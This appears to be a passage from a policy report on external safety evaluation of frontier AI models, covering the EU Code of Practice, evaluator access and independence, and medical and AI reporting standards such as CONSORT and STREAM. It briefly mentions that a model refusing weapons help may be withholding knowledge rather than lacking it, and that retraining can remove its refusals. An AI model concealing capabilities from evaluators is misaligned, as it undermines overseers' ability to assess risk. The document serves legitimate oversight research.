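CADE's *AI office opens signature process for General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Office planned to publish the first signatories on 1 August 2025, a day before the legal duties began. About 26 companies were on the list, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Kroet (2025) of Euronews.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint has some basis, since the Act does not explicitly require developers to hire external evaluators. The drafters thought such testing followed from the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they cited a recital in the Act that mentions independent external testing.

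xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it singled out the copyright rules. It therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Partial signing lets a company endorse an evaluation standard without accepting unrelated rules, and Appia or the AI Evaluation Consensus could offer something similar. The danger is that companies will sign only the parts they already follow.

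By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's official page, listed 21 full signatories and xAI. The full signatories were:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- **Elsewhere, or with a base that the page doesn't give:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

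The page has no explanation of why the list is shorter than the original 26. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are still missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight major developers with the code's rules on outside testing. Signatures to the safety chapter cover four of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai.

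The total also overstates support for the evaluation standard. Many of the 21 companies probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so signing it imposed no obligations on them. The few that do have such models get a legal benefit from signing, which makes their motives unclear. A company might sign because it thinks the evaluation rules are good, or because its lawyers think following them is cheaper than inventing an alternative. Meta's refusal does show that large companies could decline to sign. But in Caillaud and Tirole's terms, a signature is weaker evidence of a text's quality when the signer benefits from signing.

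### What counts as appropriate access

The code tells companies to give evaluators deeper access to a model "as appropriate". Its glossary says that appropriate measures may use best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If those providers all gave evaluators very limited access, they could argue that limited access was best practice. The AI Office would have grounds to reject that argument, because the code has a general aim of reducing systemic risk and requires evaluations themselves to be at least state of the art.

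*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make the phrase more precise, and matches each to one of the glossary's terms.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
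| 2 | They can also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information | A large jump in ability | State of the art |
| 3 | They have full access to its internal workings, can retrain it and get comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

The level of access can decide the outcome of a test. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, an evaluator with the first level of access may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An evaluator who can retrain the model can remove the refusals and find out. Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms could address most of these concerns, as they do in other industries, though some of the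 technical tools aren't yet practical on a large scale.

Their levels are a proposal that the AI Office doesn't have to use. They also match current practice to the code's lowest term, which may be too generous to companies, because a common practice can still be inadequate for the risk. But an evaluator could use the table to ask a company for "level 2" instead of negotiating each item separately.

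### Scoring the evaluators

The code requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It doesn't specify how much money amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator is presumably independent of a company that provides 2% of its income and not of one that provides 80%, but many real cases fall in between. Transluce would be a difficult case because it depends partly on donations from Anthropic's employees.

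The AI Office is working on a scoring system to settle such questions. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, less than three weeks before its enforcement powers began. After a public call, it had selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating advanced models and their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 took part in the workshop. They asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission published the AI Office's replies in October and said its views might change as the field develops.

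The scores could matter more than AEF-1's independence conditions, which rely mainly on disclosure, because a company that hired a low-scoring evaluator would have trouble defending its choice to the regulator. They could also revive an idea from the second draft, a list of evaluators recognised by the AI Office. The final text leaves the choice of evaluator to the company, which must explain it in its report.

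Choosing participants for their experience makes sense for a technical subject, but it probably brought in several organisations that the system will score. They benefit from criteria they can meet, as did the evaluators who wrote AEF-1. The AI Office's final say gives some protection. It could also consult people who study conflicts of interest in medicine or accounting, who have no stake in who gets the work.

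Strict scoring could also lead to less outside testing. The code lets a company go without outside testing if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. If the AI Office set requirements that only three organisations in the world met, and all three were busy, companies could release models with no outside testing and still follow the code.

### Did signatories change their evaluations?

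The clearest early evidence is discouraging. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic had by then signed the code, which gives 20 business days as an example of testing time. This doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is only an example, the evaluators may have prepared their tests beforehand, and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet the requirement. But signing the code clearly hadn't made month-long outside tests normal. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described external evaluators as usually getting days rather than weeks.

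Some later changes look more likely to have resulted from the code. Three signatories gave Transluce special access for its mental health evaluation, and the code names public mental health as an area where companies should look for systemic risks. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access after the AI Office had begun enforcement. However, the evaluators' letter and the White House accord could equally explain that decision, and no public evidence links it to the code.

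METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a free template for the safety policy that the code requires, and it includes a section on outside assessors. A company could copy it to meet that requirement quickly without improving its tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* expects public summaries to help outsiders check companies' safety work, since several companies had published no safety policy before the code. But companies have to publish these summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

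The AI Office is in a much better position to find out, because it receives the full reports. Without revealing anything about a particular test, it could publish the median number of days that outside evaluators had with each company's models, and how often companies used the exemption for failing to find an evaluator. Researchers could then compare signatories with companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, before and after August 2025. That comparison would measure only the effect of signing, because both groups have been under the same law all along.

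## Reporting standards in medicine and in AI model reports

Medical journals have been endorsing a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) since 1996, and dozens of studies have compared endorsing and non-endorsing journals to see whether endorsement leads authors to report trials more fully. AI now has similar checklists, but AI companies publish their own test results and don't need an editor's approval.

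### What a journal does when it endorses CONSORT

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients get a treatment. If the doctor enrolling patients can guess that the next one will get the treatment, the doctor may choose a healthier person for that place, and the treatment will look better than it is. Researchers guard against this by hiding upcoming assignments from the doctor, which they call "allocation concealment". Readers can judge this safeguard only if the report explains how it worked. In the mid-1990s, a group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors wrote CONSORT because they were concerned about poor reporting. It has a checklist of what to report and a diagram showing how many patients joined, dropped out and were included in the final analysis.

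Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, count a journal as an endorser if it does any of the following:

- It publishes an editorial endorsing the checklist or the diagram.
- It tells authors to follow CONSORT, either as a recommendation or as a requirement.
- It makes authors submit a completed checklist or diagram with their paper.

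By this definition, a journal can endorse CONSORT with one sentence in its instructions to authors, without ever checking whether they comply. More than 600 journals and the main associations of medical editors had endorsed it by 2016, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*.

A journal that endorses CONSORT is mostly setting rules for the researchers who submit papers to it, whereas a company that signs the EU code accepts rules for itself. Even a researcher who has never heard of CONSORT has a reason to follow it if the editor might otherwise reject the paper. Having editors in the group that wrote the checklist probably helped, because they could adopt it at their own journals.

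### Do authors in endorsing journals report more?

Turner and colleagues summarise a Cochrane review, a type of study that gathers all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance. They found 50 evaluations that together checked 16,604 trials against parts of the checklist. The review covers 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about who knew which treatment patients were getting, and a total score.

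The main comparison is between endorsing and non-endorsing journals, and the table gives the results for six items. A ratio of 1.5 means adequate reporting was 50% more common in endorsing journals.

| What authors should report | Trials compared | Ratio (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How they concealed the allocation | 2,396 | 1.81 (1.25–2.61) |
| How they chose the number of patients | 1,843 | 1.61 (1.13–2.29) |
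| How they generated the random sequence | 2,231 | 1.59 (1.38–1.84) |
| The scientific reason for the trial | 513 | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) |
| Details of the treatments | 638 | 1.00 (0.95–1.05) |
| Which patients were eligible | 683 | 0.95 (0.56–1.62) |

Suppose that 30% of trial reports in non-endorsing journals describe how the allocation was concealed. A ratio of 1.81 would put the figure for endorsing journals at about 54%, with a confidence interval of 38% to 78%. That is a large improvement, but nearly half of the trial reports in endorsing journals would still omit this.

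Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level: the first four in the table and the total score. The average total score was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals, so if scores follow a bell curve, a typical trial there would outscore about 75% of the trials in other journals. The count of 25 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many outcomes come from the same trials, so a few well-run journals could raise many of them at once.

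The two items that showed no benefit may be ones that authors would report anyway. It is hard to write up a drug trial without describing the drug, but authors can easily forget to explain how they produced the random sequence, and some might prefer not to explain it.

None of this proves that endorsement caused the improvement, since the journals that endorsed CONSORT may have been stricter to begin with. Only 11 evaluations compared journals with their own earlier reporting, and those can't rule out a general improvement over time. Turner and colleagues also rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the five authors run the CONSORT group and a fourth works for it, although they conclude only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting.

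The review could also understate the effect of serious endorsement. It combines journals that require a completed checklist with journals that only mention one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how often editors checked. If half of the endorsing journals did nothing to enforce CONSORT, the average effect would be smaller than the effect at the other half.

Some journals have become stricter since then. By 2018, dozens required authors to submit a completed checklist (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?*, 2018). But authors fill in the form themselves, so an editor who doesn't compare it with the paper learns only what the authors claim to have reported.

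Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) revised CONSORT in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They surveyed 317 people in a three-round Delphi study and then held a meeting of 30 experts. The revised version has 30 items, seven of them new, and a section on open science. It is probably too early to measure its effect. The Cochrane team made a similar judgment about the 2010 revision, ending its search in March of that year because it expected the revision to need time before anyone could evaluate it.

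### CONSORT-AI

Trials of AI raise questions that the original checklist doesn't cover, such as which version of the software the doctors used. CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in September 2020, adds 14 items to the 37 in the 2010 version of CONSORT. They began with 29 candidate items, taken from a literature review and consultations with experts. In a two-round Delphi study, 103 people rated the candidates, and 31 people then settled the list at a two-day meeting. Finally, 34 people tried out the checklist to help refine its wording.

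After publication, the CONSORT-AI group contacted the editors of more than 110 medical journals, but the response seems to have been poor. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, examined 65 AI trials in 52 journals. Of those journals, 28 required the general CONSORT 2010 checklist, but only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, so endorsing a standard evidently doesn't lead a journal to endorse its extensions.

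The median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, although only ten of the 65 trials mentioned using the checklist. The figure is high partly because most of the items come from the older checklist, which authors already knew, and because Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply. Some of the new items are also hard to leave out. Every trial stated what the AI system produced, for example. But only 20% met the item on stating the software version, without which a hospital can't tell whether the trial tested the product now on sale. Only 42% met the item on whether others could access the system or its code.

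This study also offers a rough way to separate the effect of a journal's policy from the journal's quality. The 2010 checklist has no items about AI, so requiring it gives authors no direct reason to report AI details.

| Items | Journals requiring CONSORT 2010 (30 trials) | Journals requiring no guideline (35 trials) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 37 older items | 92% | 81% | 11 points |
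| The 14 AI items | 86% | 79% | 7 points |

Authors in the stricter journals did better even on the AI items, by 7 points. Martindale and colleagues suggest that these journals may scrutinise papers more closely in general. If that explains the 7 points, the requirement itself might explain only about four of the 11 points on the older items. This estimate is very rough because the percentages are medians, one extra item out of the 14 AI items is worth 7 points, and following one checklist may also make authors more thorough about everything else. Even so, much of an apparent effect of endorsement could come from the kind of journal that endorses.

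Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, looked at newer systems, nearly all of them based on large language models. Across 74 reports, authors fully reported about 49% of the applicable AI items. Ko and colleagues scored much more strictly than Martindale's study did, splitting most items into several questions and giving credit only if a report answered all of them. The 49% figure therefore doesn't mean reporting has got worse since Martindale's study.

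The nine of the 74 reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the others. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was clear for only two of the 14 items, one on how people and the AI system handled the input together and one on access to the system. Careful authors may also be more likely both to cite a guideline and to report fully.

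In less than six years, CONSORT-AI has fallen behind the technology. It requires authors to explain how they dealt with poor-quality input, which makes sense for a blurred scan. It is much less clear what "poor quality" means when the input is a patient's message to a chatbot, and none of the 72 reports to which the item applied met it in full. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and only 27% of the reports gave it. A team could therefore follow the whole checklist and still omit something others would need to repeat the trial.

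### STREAM

AI companies usually publish a model report, also called a system card, when they release an important model. Among other things, it describes tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), not experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

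STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance (3 criteria):** what the test has to do with a real threat.
- **Construction and grading (9):** how many questions there are, who wrote the answers and who or what marks the responses.
- **Elicitation (3):** which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and how they brought out its abilities.
- **Results (3):** the scores, their uncertainty and the effect of changing the test conditions.
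- **Baselines (5):** how human experts did, or another way to interpret the score.
- **Interpretation (5):** what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind and whether anyone disagreed.

On each criterion, a report scores 0 if it misses any of the minimum requirements, 0.5 if it meets them all, and 1 if it also meets most or all of the further requirements. The table applies the criterion on uncertainty to four ways of reporting the same result, using numbers from an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues.

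| What the model report gives | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An average of 47.3% | 0 | No measure of uncertainty |
| An average of 47.3% over ten runs | 0 | The number of runs earns nothing without a measure of uncertainty |
| An average of 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1–52.5% | 0.5 | Meets the minimum but omits the number of runs |
| The same average and interval, based on ten runs | 1 | Complete |

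The missing details can change how a reader understands the result. Suppose the company had decided that a score below 50% would show that the model lacked a dangerous skill. An average of 47.3% looks safe, but the interval extends above 50%, so the company should be less confident that the model lacks the skill.

McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. A company can still leave out details that would help an attacker without losing marks, as long as it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. This is a sensible compromise, because without the independent check a company could cite security to excuse almost any omission. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it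 honestly.

The project consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and leading AI companies. McCaslin and colleagues removed or adapted criteria that experts thought might reveal sensitive information. They also made adjustments after hearing from companies and third-party evaluators about the work involved.

But McCaslin and colleagues describe these experts as giving feedback and don't claim that any endorsed the result. The acknowledgements thank 28 people, two of them co-authors, but don't give their employers or identify the 23 experts, so readers can't tell which companies' staff commented. Most of the eight authors come from research and evaluation organisations, including METR and SecureBio, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation.

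### Grading companies that never signed up

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to apply a reporting standard to anything it has published. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent each company its results and considered any objections before publishing.

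The 28 criteria count as 23, since some are alternatives to one another. Of these, 16 were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one. Reporting on individual tests was much worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The most that any test reached was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. These were some of the most detailed model reports available at the time, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse.

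Such omissions can mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on questions about problems in virology laboratories, and both scored 59%. It used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single answer. The test's designers later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI disclosed the format, and the designers hadn't yet published their recommended method, so this was hardly deception. But a sentence about how the format might affect the result would have helped.

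Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had. Even so, knowing that a model is about as good as an expert is much more informative than knowing that it is better than the company's last model. In many cases the human scores were in the papers that introduced the tests, so a company could have copied them in a few minutes.

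No report met the remaining seven criteria. Three of the gaps stand out:

- No company gave a sample question, even with the dangerous parts blacked out.
- None described in full how it had brought out the model's abilities.
- None stated clearly what results would have led it to a different conclusion about the risk.

The last of these resembles committing to a plan before testing, a practice that divided the AI Evaluation Consensus panel. Companies may have good reasons to keep some prompting methods secret, but it is harder to see why they couldn't publish one redacted question.

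All three grades are baselines, because the companies published their reports before STREAM existed. Grading later reports in the same way could show whether companies have moved towards the standard, including any that follow it without saying so. Ideally, someone else would do the grading, because all three graders helped to write STREAM. They also acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

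*Audit Cards* similarly scored 20 reports by AI companies and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context. The average was 0.86. The lowest score, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The next lowest, 0.35, was for access and resources. AEF-1 later addressed these subjects, so the evaluators who wrote it were filling a gap that was partly in their own reports. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored between 0.56 and 1.44, which suggests that the quality of a report may depend a lot on which team writes it. A company that endorsed a standard could at least hold all its teams to the level of its best reports.

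### Collecting results that are already public

Grading by hand is slow. Three people needed a good deal of reading and argument to grade three model reports. Every Eval Ever, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, provides a common format for evaluation results from any source. The project has collected about 230,000 results, according to IBM's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Each record lists who produced the result, the model tested, the settings used and how to read the score.

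The project was designed to need very little cooperation, so software converts results from popular testing tools and public leaderboards, and contributors can leave fields blank. A strict format would have produced tidier records, but far fewer. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both results. IBM says that scores on nominally the same test sometimes differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers traced one conflict over a Llama model to different testing software.

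Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues built, is a tool that combines these records with information about the benchmarks and models and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The widespread lack of basic details comes mainly from two settings. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6% of cases, and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, was missing in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the records never included the evaluation plan or the limits on what the agent could use.

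Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues applied the same threshold to every test, regardless of how many questions it had. But a reader who sees a single score usually can't tell whether a second team would have got the same one.

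A field may be blank even if the developer disclosed the setting. If the database took a score from a leaderboard, the setting might be in a paper that the software never read. The figures describe only what someone can learn from the collected records, and a determined researcher could find more. The collection also over-represents English-language tests and the most advanced models.

Evaluation Cards gives no grades and has no pass mark. Reuel and colleagues wanted to make omissions visible without enforcing a particular standard. The tool therefore doesn't need to recruit endorsers and can cover companies that would have refused to endorse it, but those companies can also ignore the omissions it shows. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift", but nobody seems to have measured whether appearing in either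 database makes a developer report more.

Neither method can recover information that a company hasn't published. Outsiders can point out that a report lacks a sample question or a full account of the prompting, but they need the company's help to get it. In medicine, a journal editor can require missing details before accepting a paper. Machine-learning conferences have a similar power, and McCaslin and colleagues note that many have adopted reproducibility checklists. Model reports don't go through a conference or a journal, so no editor or reviewer can hold them back until the details are added.

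Hugging Face could do part of an editor's job. It runs a large website for sharing AI models, and Reuel and colleagues are working on integrating Evaluation Cards with it. If Hugging Face required developers to fill in a few basic fields before listing a model's scores, many would probably comply. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable models through their own services, so the rule would have little effect on the reports that STREAM was written to improve.
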